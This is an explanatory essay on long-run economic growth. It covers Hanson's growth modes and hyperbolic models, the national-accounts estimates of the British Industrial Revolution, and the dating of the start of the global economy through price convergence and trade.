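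### Days, weeks or years

Hanson then estimated how fast a next growth mode might be. He counted the growth of animal brains, with a doubling time of 34 million years, as the mode before hunting, though he conceded that brain size is not obviously a kind of output. In the CES version of the May draft, the doubling time halved 7.3 times from brains to hunting, 7.9 times from hunting to farming, and 7.2 times from farming to industry. If the next change resembles one of these three, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

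The agreement between those three numbers is less reassuring because the four-exponential curve gives a very different answer. In that curve, an extra mode between farming and industry splits one large change into two smaller ones, and the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 years (about 18 days) to 4 years. Two curves that fit the past almost equally well can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 in the next doubling time they predict.

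Estimates of when the next mode will arrive are no firmer. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, but has already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry. If industry had lasted only as many doublings as one of the earlier modes, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings while a mode dominates moves the dates to 2067 and 2075.

Across drafts, Hanson forecast faster growth but became more cautious about whether it would happen. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a likely doubling time of between one month and four years, to arrive within about fifty years. By May 2000 he expected a doubling time of weeks and thought the world economy would "likely" see such a change within a century. The December version gives a doubling time of days, and its conclusion, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*,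 gives "roughly two weeks or less". But in that version he wrote only that the economy "could" see the change, and that the evidence "weakly" suggests it. His later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, gives a doubling time of a month or less, after a change that takes no more than five years.

Hanson's May draft gives an example in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041 and nothing limits it. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BC and 2040.

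Each of these modes is exponential, so none reaches infinity in a finite time. But Roodman points out that an endless series of ever-faster modes would. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted nine doublings, it would end after 18 weeks. If the mode after that were 150 times faster, it would end in less than a day. Infinitely many such modes fit into a finite time, just as infinitely many shrinking doublings do.

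Taken over several transitions, the growth modes also imply a value of B. In the CES figures, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the doubling time halved 7.9 times, and it doubled 7.6 times under farming before the doubling time halved 7.2 times. Dividing the halvings by the doublings gives about 0.9 in both cases. A regular series of growth modes therefore follows a hyperbola with B of about 0.9, and a few dozen rough estimates are poor evidence for telling the two apart. They differ in what they imply between transitions. A hyperbola implies that the growth rate should be rising now, while a series of growth modes implies that it can stay level for a long time and then jump.

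Hanson expects the series of growth modes to end, and thinks the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades at most. Even with a "slow" doubling time of two years, a mode that lasted twenty doublings would be over in forty years.

### Where the premodern numbers come from

Both the hyperbola and the growth modes depend on population estimates for periods before anyone counted people. The usual source is the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), which Kremer used, as DeLong and Hanson did later. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a blog by an ancient historian, describes such books as "mostly built on sand" and complains that social scientists treat their numbers as solid. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets, including the Atlas, and finds that all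 of them rely on "educated guess-work".

Population estimates are very uncertain even for well-studied places. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty. The same post argues that McEvedy and Jones tended to assume exponential growth and chose numbers to match. If so, part of the exponential pattern that Hanson found was built into his data. However, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also used DeLong's series and found growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy. That rules out a single constant rate for all of history, but not three or four constant rates in succession.

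Premodern output is not a separate check on population either, because DeLong derived it from population. The hunting mode has only two estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and one of them comes from genetic evidence. Such evidence gives "effective population size", a measure of genetic diversity that, a commenter under Garfinkel's post warns, can be vastly smaller than the number of people alive. It can even fall while the population grows, for example when one tribe wipes out and replaces another. Hanson himself calls the data for the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

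In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what he believes is a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The modern figures are uncertain too. He recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

A small error in the population data can decide whether growth appears to have accelerated. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 0 is too low and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a 100-fold increase over the earlier 10,000 years. That is quite plausible, so the evidence for acceleration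 disappears. This arithmetic comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration but agreed with Garfinkel that the data for these centuries are mostly unreliable.

### Growth before 1700

Garfinkel argues that only the premodern data can distinguish one long acceleration from a one-off transition, since everybody agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution. He gives the example of an imaginary population that does not grow at all before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2 per cent. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to this population gives a B above zero, although the growth rate jumped only once. Kremer's result for the full million years therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

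Garfinkel fitted the equation to population data up to 1700 and got a B somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. When he started in 10,000 BC and added later data one point at a time, B did not become clearly greater than zero until about 1750. Weighting each estimate by the length of time it covers made B positive, but mainly because of a single estimate for 10,000 to 5,000 BC, when farming began. Without that estimate, the evidence for acceleration disappeared.

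This is evidence against B = 1. It is weaker evidence against B = 0.55, the value Roodman prefers, which lies only just outside the interval. Garfinkel later agreed with Roodman that whether B exceeds zero matters more than whether it equals one.

Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting the radiocarbon-dated remains, such as human bones and charcoal, that survive from each period in a region, on the assumption that more people leave more remains. They correct for older remains being more likely to have disappeared. Most of the published graphs that Garfinkel examined show large, concentrated bursts of growth, which the original studies often attribute to the start of intensive farming in the region. After many of the bursts, population levelled off or even fell. Growth during the few thousand years around a burst was about as fast as the usual estimates for the world between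 the years 1 and 1500. If growth had been accelerating steadily, those early bursts should have been much slower.

This is the best evidence for separate transitions, but it isn't strong. Garfinkel worked from the graphs rather than reanalysing the dates, and he put the chance that the graphs are useless for this question at about one in three. Christiano doubts that counts of remains can track population at all when people are changing how they live and what they make. He also suspects that researchers decide when intensive farming "began" by looking for the point where the curve turns up, and Garfinkel conceded that this was possible.

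Garfinkel concluded that a one-off transition fits the record at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend, and that nobody knows much about premodern growth. He prefers the transition account mostly because of other evidence. Large differences in growth between countries have little to do with their size. South Korea, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, probably because of its institutions. In the early modern period, China had about thirty times Britain's population but, on the usual view, made almost no technological progress. He also thinks that growth in farming societies came mainly from new crops, more cultivated land and bigger markets, and that organised science played almost no part.

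If the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BC had today's population, on a planet big enough to feed it, they would have as many potential inventors as the modern world. If early inventions are also slightly easier to make than later ones, Kremer's theory has the strange implication that their economy would soon grow much faster than the modern one. Garfinkel admits that this example stretches the theory unfairly, but it explains why he thinks a theory based on population alone leaves out too much.

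### Parameters, noise and the centuries after 1500

Christiano mainly objects that three exponentials are a more complicated hypothesis than one accelerating curve. They need more adjustable numbers, which makes each specific choice of those numbers less likely in advance, so they have to fit the data enough better to make up for that. He also thinks people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because of the kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

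He finds the period after 1500 especially damaging, since growth clearly accelerated for centuries and three exponentials fit it terribly. Hanson's table supports him, because Hanson needed a fourth exponential, which he could not interpret, to fit this period by simply adding exponentials. Garfinkel replied that nobody should expect a messy transition to look like the sum of two clean curves. Population figures for most of the world were still guesses, and potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a one-off boost.

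They also disagree about how much the farming era should count. Christiano expects growth to speed up after a certain number of doublings, however many years those take. On that view, 10,000 BC to 1500 provides about a third of the evidence, as much as the five centuries after it. If changes in growth are equally likely in any year, the long farming era matters far more. The data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what to expect before looking at the data.

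Christiano can also treat much of history as noise. In models like Roodman's, random events can easily shift an industrial revolution by 500 years, so the gap between Britain and China would not need a deeper explanation. According to Garfinkel, about a quarter of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC take off before the year 1. This randomness makes the model hard to refute with any one country's history, but it also means the model explains very little about why growth took off when and where it did.

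Roodman complained that no earlier author in this literature except Kremer had stated a full statistical model with explicit assumptions about errors, without which any curve can be said to fit. He included Hanson and Garfinkel in this criticism. Garfinkel then said that, in his own test, he would call the record consistent with hyperbolic growth if accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 gave a B not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of his rough interval for B is about 0.5, almost exactly at that threshold.

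### If growth came in episodes

Roodman wanted to know whether the apparent revolutions were just random variation around a smooth trend, and concluded that within his own model they were not. When fitted to world output up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. That is a mild surprise by statistical standards, but he conceded that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic" and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

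Roodman objects that Hanson's curves, taken literally, imply that tiny farming and industrial economies were already growing among our ancestors two million years ago and simply took a long time to become visible. He wants an equation in which the present state of the economy determines when the next episode comes, but he had not found a simple one. Hanson suggests, without an equation, that a new mode may need a minimum size, density or level of technology, or that each economy may get more chances to discover one as it grows. Both ideas make large economies more likely to speed up, which restores part of Kremer's account.

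Holden Karnofsky, who was Roodman's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes that there would still be a good chance of explosive growth this century if history were a series of growth modes. He admits that the case would be somewhat weaker, since nothing guarantees that the modes follow a pattern. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps make at least one more jump more likely than not, though he adds that the exact probability depends on one's starting assumptions. With only two past cases, those assumptions largely determine the estimate.

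## What national accounts show about the British Industrial Revolution

Hanson's series of growth modes includes two past jumps between modes, and only the later one, from farming to industry, left enough records to follow year by year. The best records are British, since Britain industrialised first. For more than sixty years, economic historians have been estimating Britain's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, for centuries when no government collected such figures. Early estimates showed growth rising sharply in the late 18th century, but later ones show a much gentler rise.

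### Rebuilding output before official statistics

Most of the work consists of estimating physical quantities one product at a time. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010) estimates England's wheat output by multiplying the acres sown by the yield per acre, then subtracting the grain farmers kept as seed. The yields come from farm accounts and probate inventories (lists of the goods people left when they died). The estimated yield after subtracting seed is about 14 bushels an acre in the 1700s and 28 in the 1860s. For industry, the paper often uses goods that the government taxed, such as soap, paper and beer, because tax officials had counted them. It measures printing by the number of new book titles in English.

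Services left much less evidence. Broadberry and van Leeuwen assumed that domestic service grew exactly as fast as the population, so their series can't show any change in domestic service output per person. They measured government output by its spending, adjusted for prices, so higher spending during a war counts as economic growth.

Tons of iron can't be added to bushels of wheat, so each product needs a weight. The weight is usually the product's share of value added, which is the value of what producers sell minus the value of the materials they buy.

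Estimates of industrial growth can depend heavily on the weight given to each industry. In 1955 the economist Walther Hoffmann published an index of British industry from series that covered only 56 per cent of industrial output, and he scaled them all up to represent 100 per cent. Those series included cotton and iron, which grew much faster than most other industries, so he nearly doubled their influence. If, for example, cotton makes up 6 per cent of industry and grows by 7 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent, industry as a whole grows by 1.36 per cent a year. Doubling cotton's weight to 12 per cent raises the figure to 1.72 per cent, which overstates growth by more than a quarter. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley independently found this mistake and corrected it by scaling up only the industries other than cotton and iron.

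The weights given to farming, industry and services matter less, because these large sectors grew at more similar rates. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures, they grew by 1.1, 2.2 and 1.4 per cent a year respectively between 1780 and 1801. Combining those rates with either the 1759 or the 1801 weights gives GDP growth of about 1.6 per cent a year.

Historians can also add up incomes such as wages, rents and profits in the money of the time, then divide by a price index to remove inflation. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who produced the first national accounts for the period in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, did this for much of the 19th century. The results depend heavily on the money totals and the price index. Deane and Cole estimated that the money value of British output grew 2.3-fold between 1801 and 1851, from £232 million to £523 million. Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimated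 that it grew only 1.45-fold over the same period, from £348 million to £505 million.

### From take-off to gradual acceleration

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990), summarise Deane and Cole's work as showing long, gradual and faltering growth from the late 17th century that gathered pace from the 1780s. Berg and Hudson put the peak rates in Deane and Cole's estimates, which fall in the early 19th century, at about 3 per cent a year for GDP and 4 per cent for industry. These rates were high for any economy of the time and supported the idea of a "take-off".

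Crafts and Harley cut the growth estimates in the 1980s. Crafts corrected the industrial weights and showed that Deane and Cole's price index made commerce appear to grow implausibly fast. Crafts and Harley restated the revised view in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992). The table compares their estimates of GDP growth, in per cent a year, with later ones from Broadberry and van Leeuwen.

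| Period | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Population | GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

The two GDP columns differ mostly because of their farming estimates. Crafts and Harley estimated that farm output grew by 0.13 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, while Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimated 0.74. Crafts had inferred farm output from what people would have bought at the prices and incomes of the time, but Broadberry and van Leeuwen added up crops and animals. Over the whole period from 1700 to 1830, the two columns show almost the same GDP growth, at 1.06 and 1.04 per cent a year. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because Broadberry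 and van Leeuwen reused many of the same industrial series and used similar weights.

Before 1830, population growth absorbed most of the growth in British output. Income per head grew by about a quarter of 1 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830, and at that rate it would take about 280 years to double. This estimate depends on conditions in the first and last years of the period. Using ten-year averages at each end, Broadberry and van Leeuwen get 0.42 per cent a year, which is still slower than in the two decades before 1801. By both estimates, the large rise in income per head came after 1830, two generations after the famous inventions in cotton spinning and steam.

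Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain, also rose gradually. Crafts put it at 0.2 per cent a year from 1760 to 1801, 0.7 per cent from 1801 to 1831 and 1.0 per cent from 1831 to 1860. He thought cotton alone might account for half of all productivity gains in manufacturing. The post *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* quotes a survey in which Crafts describes the new consensus as "an episode of gradual acceleration in labour productivity growth", rather than the dramatic take-off of the older view.

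### Income and wages since the Middle Ages

If growth was slow during the Industrial Revolution, incomes in 1700 must have been higher than people once thought, because the later level is fairly well known. In *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) used the records of medieval manors to extend the accounts back to 1270. They found that income per head grew by 0.20 per cent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, more than doubling, and by 0.48 per cent a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870, doubling again. A 2015 book of the same name by Broadberry and colleagues kept the finding that income per head doubled over the medieval and early modern periods. The growth came in bursts, and the strongest before 1700 were during the Black Death crisis of the 14th century and in the second half of the 17th century.

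Wage records had suggested a much bleaker picture, with no lasting improvement in real wages (wages adjusted for prices) between the late 13th century and the middle of the 19th. The economic historian Gregory Clark used wages, rents and the return on capital to estimate that English productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reached a different result from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series for such a long period. They reasoned that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and wages fall as population rises. Their simplest version, in logarithms, is

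wage = constant + productivity − α × population

where α sets how steeply wages fall. To estimate α, they compared the 1340s with the 1360s, on the assumption that the Black Death was the main thing that changed wages and population in between. The answer was 0.70. With that value, a plague that halved the population would raise wages by about 62 per cent without any improvement in technology.

This explains most of the medieval wage record. Population halved between 1300 and 1450 and wages rose a lot, then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity can't have grown much over those three centuries. After that, population and wages began to rise together. Under the equation, this can happen only if productivity is rising.

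Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to 1600, but they put the chance that it began before the 1640s at only 60 per cent. Their estimates for the Industrial Revolution depend heavily on how they measure productivity. With only land and labour in the model, productivity grows 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 19 per cent a decade afterwards. When they add capital, the figures drop to 3 and 16 per cent. When they also let land become less important after 1760, the figures drop to 2 and 5 per cent.

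The last change matters so much because coal-burning steam engines supplied energy that had previously come from fields and forests. In the preferred model, a 1 per cent increase in land raised output by 0.54 per cent before industrialisation but only 0.29 per cent in 1860. Population growth therefore pushed wages down less, so the model can explain rising wages with less productivity growth. Those who count this reduced dependence on land as technological progress can reasonably prefer the larger figures, which make the Industrial Revolution look much more abrupt.

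The model can't be used to date the start of the Industrial Revolution, because Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the second acceleration at 1810 in advance. Their growth rates also changed between drafts. The abstract of the first draft, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues (2023) gave 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770, and the published version by Bouscasse and colleagues (2025) gives 2 per cent for the first two centuries. All three versions kept the starting date of 1600.

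| Estimate | What it measures | Growth, per cent a year | When growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | British GDP | About 3 at its peak | From the 1780s |
| Crafts and Harley | British GDP | 0.7 (1700–60), 0.6 (1760–80), 1.4 (1780–1801), 1.9 (1801–30) | Gradually after 1780 |
| Broadberry and colleagues | GDP per head, England then Britain | 0.20 (1270–1700), 0.48 (1700–1870) | In bursts, the later ones in 1780–1801 and 1830–70 |
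| Bouscasse and colleagues | English productivity | 0 (before 1600), 0.2 (1600–1800), 0.5 (1810–60) | Around 1600, and again in 1810 by assumption |

The last two rows conflict less than they seem to. Income per head could rise during the Black Death crisis without any gain in productivity, because the survivors had more land each, and the burst in the late 17th century came after 1600. Longer working years may account for some of the rest. In one estimate that Bouscasse and colleagues use, days worked per worker fell after the Black Death, recovered by the early 17th century and then rose well above their old level. A labourer who works more days at the same daily wage produces and earns more in a year. But historians disagree about how much working days changed.

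The model may also explain "Engels' Pause", the period in which industry grew but wages did not. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and in some series the pause lasts a few decades into the 19th century. Friedrich Engels thought that factory owners had kept the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think that rapid population growth held wages down, as the economic historian Robert Allen had also concluded from different data. If they are right, the pause is a poor guide to how new machines would affect wages in a country whose population is no longer growing quickly.

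### Was "industrial revolution" the wrong name?

The economic historian Rondo Cameron called "industrial revolution" a misnomer, arguing that the changes were gradual and never only industrial. J. H. Clapham and others had already stressed in the 1920s and 1930s that the change was slow and incomplete. The revised national accounts added quantitative evidence for this view. If income per head barely grew before 1830 and cotton was a small exception in a mostly traditional economy, it is hard to call the change a revolution.

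People who lived through the Industrial Revolution did not think the change was slow. In 1806 the magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". Berg and Hudson argue that he was right and that national accounts are the wrong tool for detecting the change he saw.

Berg and Hudson first question the quality of the data. Crafts's weights came from tables of occupations based mainly on burial records. Peter Lindert, who helped to compile the tables, warned that even for broad groups such as industry or farming the margin of error could be as high as 60 per cent. The industrial series left out food processing, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering, among others. Small firms, which Berg and Hudson think accounted for much of the expansion, often left no records.

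If the industries missing from the accounts made up a fifth of the economy, they would have had to grow by 7.4 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830 to bring total growth from the measured 1.9 per cent back up to 3 per cent. At that rate, their output would have increased more than eightfold in thirty years. A few trades might have grown that fast, but a fifth of the economy almost certainly did not. The omissions are a good reason to doubt small differences in the estimated growth rates, but they can't easily restore the sharp take-off in older estimates.

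The regional argument is harder to answer. Output of British wool textiles rose by 150 per cent over the 18th century, which is less than 1 per cent a year, but Yorkshire's share of that output rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent. Yorkshire's production must therefore have grown about 7.5-fold, while production in the rest of the country grew by only a quarter. Yorkshire had changed its products, its credit and its selling methods, while parts of the country were losing industry. The same national growth rate could have come from weavers in every county gradually making more cloth in the old way. Berg and Hudson add that capital and labour mostly moved within regions at the time, so a national average describes an economy that was not yet a single unit.

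They also object to dividing the economy into a modern sector and a stagnant traditional one. Cotton manufacturers commonly ran steam-powered spinning mills and also employed hand weavers who worked at home. Peter Stubs, a file maker in Warrington, also kept an inn and brewed beer, and he used the dregs from the barrels to strengthen his files. Growth is also not a reliable sign of new methods. Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, pointed out that paper-making moved into factories but grew slowly, while coal mining grew at a respectable rate and still relied mostly on manual work.

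The largest gap in the evidence is work by women and children. Burial records seldom give their occupations, wage books often leave them out, and most studies of living standards in the period counted only men's earnings. Yet employers sought out women and children. The original spinning jenny, for example, had a horizontal wheel that required a posture most comfortable for children aged nine to twelve. Berg and Hudson think the share of women and children in manufacturing for the market probably peaked during the Industrial Revolution, though they admit it is extremely difficult to measure.

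This gap doesn't necessarily mean that growth was faster than the accounts show. A series built on yards of cloth or tons of iron includes what women and children made, even if their work went unrecorded. Leaving them out affects the weights and the count of workers. If their labour grew faster than men's, total labour input grew faster than the estimates assume, and productivity grew more slowly. Berg and Hudson's point is stronger as a description of working life than as a correction to the growth rates. A large part of the population took up new kinds of supervised labour within a few decades.

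Deane and Cole had already worried that national totals could hide the important causes of growth, because a preindustrial economy does not fit the categories of modern accounting. The misnomer argument relies on national accounts, which measure how much more people produced, while Berg and Hudson's reply is mainly about changes in how and where people worked. A society can reorganise its work quickly while its average output rises slowly, particularly if new workers need training and early machines keep breaking down.

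### Out of farming before the factories

Much of the move away from farming took place before there were any factories. Bouscasse and colleagues cite estimates by Wallis, Colson and Chilosi in which farming's share of English workers was stable through the 16th century and then began a long, large fall around 1600. E. A. Wrigley and Leigh Shaw-Taylor, who studied occupations, also date much of the shift to before the classic period of the Industrial Revolution. People who left farming before then mostly took up spinning, weaving, metalwork and other trades in homes and small workshops, or went into services.

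In the weights that Broadberry and van Leeuwen use, farming already made up only 28 per cent of the value of British output in 1700, against 38 per cent for industry and 34 per cent for services. Industrial output then grew more than fivefold by 1830, while total output grew less than fourfold. Yet industry's share was slightly lower in 1841, at 36 per cent, because industrial goods had become much cheaper relative to food and services. Someone who had only the shares could wrongly conclude that there had been no industrial revolution.

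Occupational records have some of the same faults as the accounts. They usually describe men, and they list only one job for people who might have farmed in summer and woven cloth in winter. A man who appears as a weaver in one record and a labourer in another may not have changed his work. These problems make the pace of the shift uncertain, but they would produce a false turning point around 1600 only if they changed sharply at that time.

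The move out of farming, which did not need steam power, began about a century and a half before the mechanisation of cotton, though people often treat the two changes as one.

### How slow the start was, and why the change lasted

The timing of growth also differed between sectors after 1700. In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's series, industrial growth sped up from about 1740 to 1840 and then tapered off. Services sped up from about 1780. Farm output grew by about 0.7 per cent a year before 1780, 1.1 per cent from 1780 to 1800 and 0.5 per cent from 1800 to 1830, with no lasting acceleration. These differences are what we should expect from overlapping transitions, and they fit poorly with a single economy-wide break.

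Averaged over long periods, British growth looks more like a step change than a runaway curve. The change took at least half a century, from about 1780 to after 1830. Total output sped up by 1801, but income per head did so convincingly only after 1830. GDP growth rose from 0.63 per cent a year in 1700–1760 to 2.40 per cent in 1830–1870, while output grew about fivefold between the middles of those periods. The hyperbolic equation fits those changes with a B of about 0.8, but it puts infinite output at around 1900, and the acceleration ended instead.

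Income per head grew by 1.22 per cent a year between 1830 and 1870, nearly four times the rate of the previous 130 years. Forty years of growth alone would not prove that the change was permanent, since ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic all had long periods of prosperity that faded. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, this normally happens when productivity growth stops. Population then catches up, as in Kremer's model, and wages fall back. After a shock, wages in the model take more than a century to get halfway back to their old level, so prosperity can last for several generations and still be temporary.

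The change in Britain was that land came to limit growth less. If land were as important as it was before industrialisation, steady productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually raise wages to about four times their level without that growth, and population growth would then stop them rising further. With land as unimportant as it had become by 1860, the same productivity growth would raise wages about nineteenfold.

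## What prices and trade volumes show about the start of a global economy

Coal and imported food both helped make land less of a limit on British growth. Imported food was part of a different transition from coal, the growth of a world economy in which distant places affect one another's prices, diets and jobs. Historians disagree by about 250 years over when that economy began, mainly because they look for different signs of it.

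### The price gap between two ports

Suppose a bushel of wheat costs $1.00 in Chicago and $1.58 in Liverpool, and carrying it between them costs 40 cents, including freight, tariffs, insurance and any monopoly profit. A merchant who ships a bushel makes 18 cents, so merchants ship more. Their buying raises the price in Chicago and their selling lowers it in Liverpool, until the gap is 40 cents and another shipment earns nothing. If the cost of carriage then falls to 16 cents, the gap shrinks to 16 cents too. Economists call this narrowing *price convergence* and use it to test whether two markets have become one.

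*When Did Globalization Begin?* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2000) reports that wheat cost 57.6 per cent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, 17.8 per cent more in 1895 and 15.6 per cent more in 1912. Atlantic tariffs did not fall over those years, so the cause must have been cheaper transport by rail and steamship. Bacon prices converged later because the meat trade had to wait for refrigeration. Bacon cost 92.5 per cent more in London than in Cincinnati in 1870, 92.3 per cent more in 1895 and 17.9 per cent more in 1913. Convergence has a limit, since a price gap can't stay below the cost of transport for long. Nearly all the narrowing in wheat prices happened in the first 25 years.

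Trade volumes are a less reliable guide than prices. Findlay and O'Rourke, in *Commodity Market Integration, 1500–2000*, point out that trade can grow simply because supply or demand has grown. England's population rose two and a half times between 1450 and 1750, which could have increased pepper imports even if shipping had not become cheaper.

Early modern trade from Asia to Europe grew faster than Western European output but remained small. De Vries (2010), in *The limits of globalization in the early modern world*, calculates that the tonnage arriving by the Cape of Good Hope grew by 1.1 per cent a year for three centuries, a 25-fold increase. Western European output grew by about 0.4 per cent a year, so this trade became roughly eight times as large relative to output. Yet by the end of the period it amounted to about 50,000 tons a year, which one large modern container ship could carry,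 or about a pound of goods for each European.

### The case for the 1820s

O'Rourke and Williamson argue that intercontinental trade barely affected most people before the 19th century. Ships mainly carried luxuries that Europe did not produce, such as spices, so imports did not compete with European producers or change the price of basic goods.

The main test uses English land, wages and prices from 1565 to 1936. When a country feeds itself, having less land per worker makes food more expensive and raises rents relative to wages. The link between land and food prices should weaken when the country imports grain, because foreign supply then helps set the price of food. Before 1828, the correlation between land per worker and the price of farm goods relative to industrial goods was −0.956, an almost perfect inverse relationship. When land per worker fell by 1 per cent, the relative price of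 farm goods rose by about 0.9 per cent, but this relationship disappeared after 1828.

O'Rourke and Williamson give good evidence that the British economy worked differently before and after 1828. The evidence for a break in the 19th century is strong, but the evidence that it came in the 1820s is much weaker. They chose 1828 in advance, because in that year Britain replaced its ban on grain imports at low prices with a tariff that varied with the price. A real break in the 1840s, when Britain repealed the Corn Laws that protected its farmers, could produce much the same contrast. Their freight rates suggest a switch somewhere between 1820 and 1850, and most of their wheat, meat and metal prices start in 1870. Egyptian cotton cost 42 per cent more in Liverpool than in Alexandria in 1824–32, 63 per cent more in 1837–46 and only 5 per cent more in the 1890s.

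### Tea, pepper and nutmeg before 1800

Later research has overturned O'Rourke and Williamson's claim that price gaps between Europe and Asia showed no sustained narrowing before the 19th century. According to de Vries, black tea cost about eight times as much in Amsterdam as in Canton in 1715–18, and about twice as much in 1785–89. O'Rourke and Williamson's tea price data ended around 1710, just before the gap began to narrow.

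The fullest evidence comes from the archives of the Dutch East India Company, which the economic historian Pim de Zwart used to track the prices of 16 goods that made up over 90 per cent of the company's trade. De Zwart and Flynn report in *The Significance of Early Globalization* that the gap between Asian and Dutch prices narrowed for ten of these goods between 1600 and 1800, widened for five and showed no trend for one. It narrowed fastest, sometimes by 1 per cent a year, where the company competed with other buyers, as for tea in China and textiles in India. The gap stayed very wide for the spices over which the company held a monopoly.

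O'Rourke (2018), in *Economic History and Contemporary Challenges to Globalization*, accepted that some prices converged before 1800 but argued that they converged much faster afterwards. De Vries agrees with him about the scale of convergence. He finds that the Dutch company's average mark-up fell from 3.97 times the purchase price in the 1640s to 2.37 times in the 1760s, partly because it switched to goods that faced more competition. But he thinks the costs of doing business in Asia stayed too high for markets to merge.

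A price test can miss large effects of trade, as the history of nutmeg shows. To control the supply, the Dutch killed or expelled almost everyone on the Banda Islands, where nutmeg grew, and set up plantations. The price gap did not narrow, so by the usual test the islands did not become more integrated with the world market, even though European trade had destroyed their society.

### Manila in 1571

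The historians Dennis Flynn and Arturo Giráldez reject prices as the criterion for when global trade began. In *Born with a "Silver Spoon"* (1995), they date it to 1571, when Spain founded Manila. Ships already linked Europe with the Americas and with Asia. Manila added a direct, permanent link between Asia and the Americas, so that all the populated continents were in regular exchange.

Silver drove trade on the new route. *The Founding of Manila and the Origin of Global Trade, 1571* (2004), a summary on the blog Far Outliers, explains that China had converted its taxes and money to silver, which came to be worth about twice as much there as in the rest of the world. Merchants could therefore profit by shipping American silver to Manila and exchanging it for Chinese silk and porcelain. Price gaps also drove the wheat trade, but the gap in silver prices was slow to close. De Vries notes that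 silver prices in China approached European levels for a time after 1640 and for longer after 1750, and he attributes this mostly to falling demand for silver in China.

The strongest evidence for an early date is biological. Diseases from Europe and Africa killed up to 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas by the middle of the 17th century. American crops also spread overseas. The sweet potato probably reached New Guinea through the Philippines. It grows at higher altitudes than older root crops, so the highland population grew rapidly. Hardly any trade took place, and the effect could not have shown up in any price series.

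But these effects did not begin together in 1571. The epidemics started after Columbus's voyage of 1492, and China's population boom, which American crops helped to feed, came mainly in the 18th century. The Pacific route also carried far fewer ships than the route round the Cape. About 450 European ships crossed the Pacific between 1521 and 1769, whereas nearly 11,000 left Europe for Asia round the Cape between 1497 and 1795. In *Born Again*, Flynn and Giráldez (2007) reply that statistics can't settle when something so broad began. That is reasonable for epidemics and crops, but it also means almost no measurement could count against their date of 1571.

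De Vries distinguishes *soft globalisation*, which is lasting contact that changes the societies involved, from *hard globalisation*, which is the integration of markets, measured by price convergence. He concludes that only soft globalisation took place in the centuries before 1800, while De Zwart and Flynn think both did. The proposed starting dates for globalisation conflict less than the argument suggests, because each marks the start of something different.

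| Date | What started | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1571 | Regular exchange between all the populated continents | Voyages, silver, crops and disease |
| 17th and 18th centuries | Narrower price gaps for many Asian goods sold in Europe | Records of the trading companies |
| About 1820 to 1850 | Foreign supply affecting British food prices, wages and rents | English land, wages and prices |
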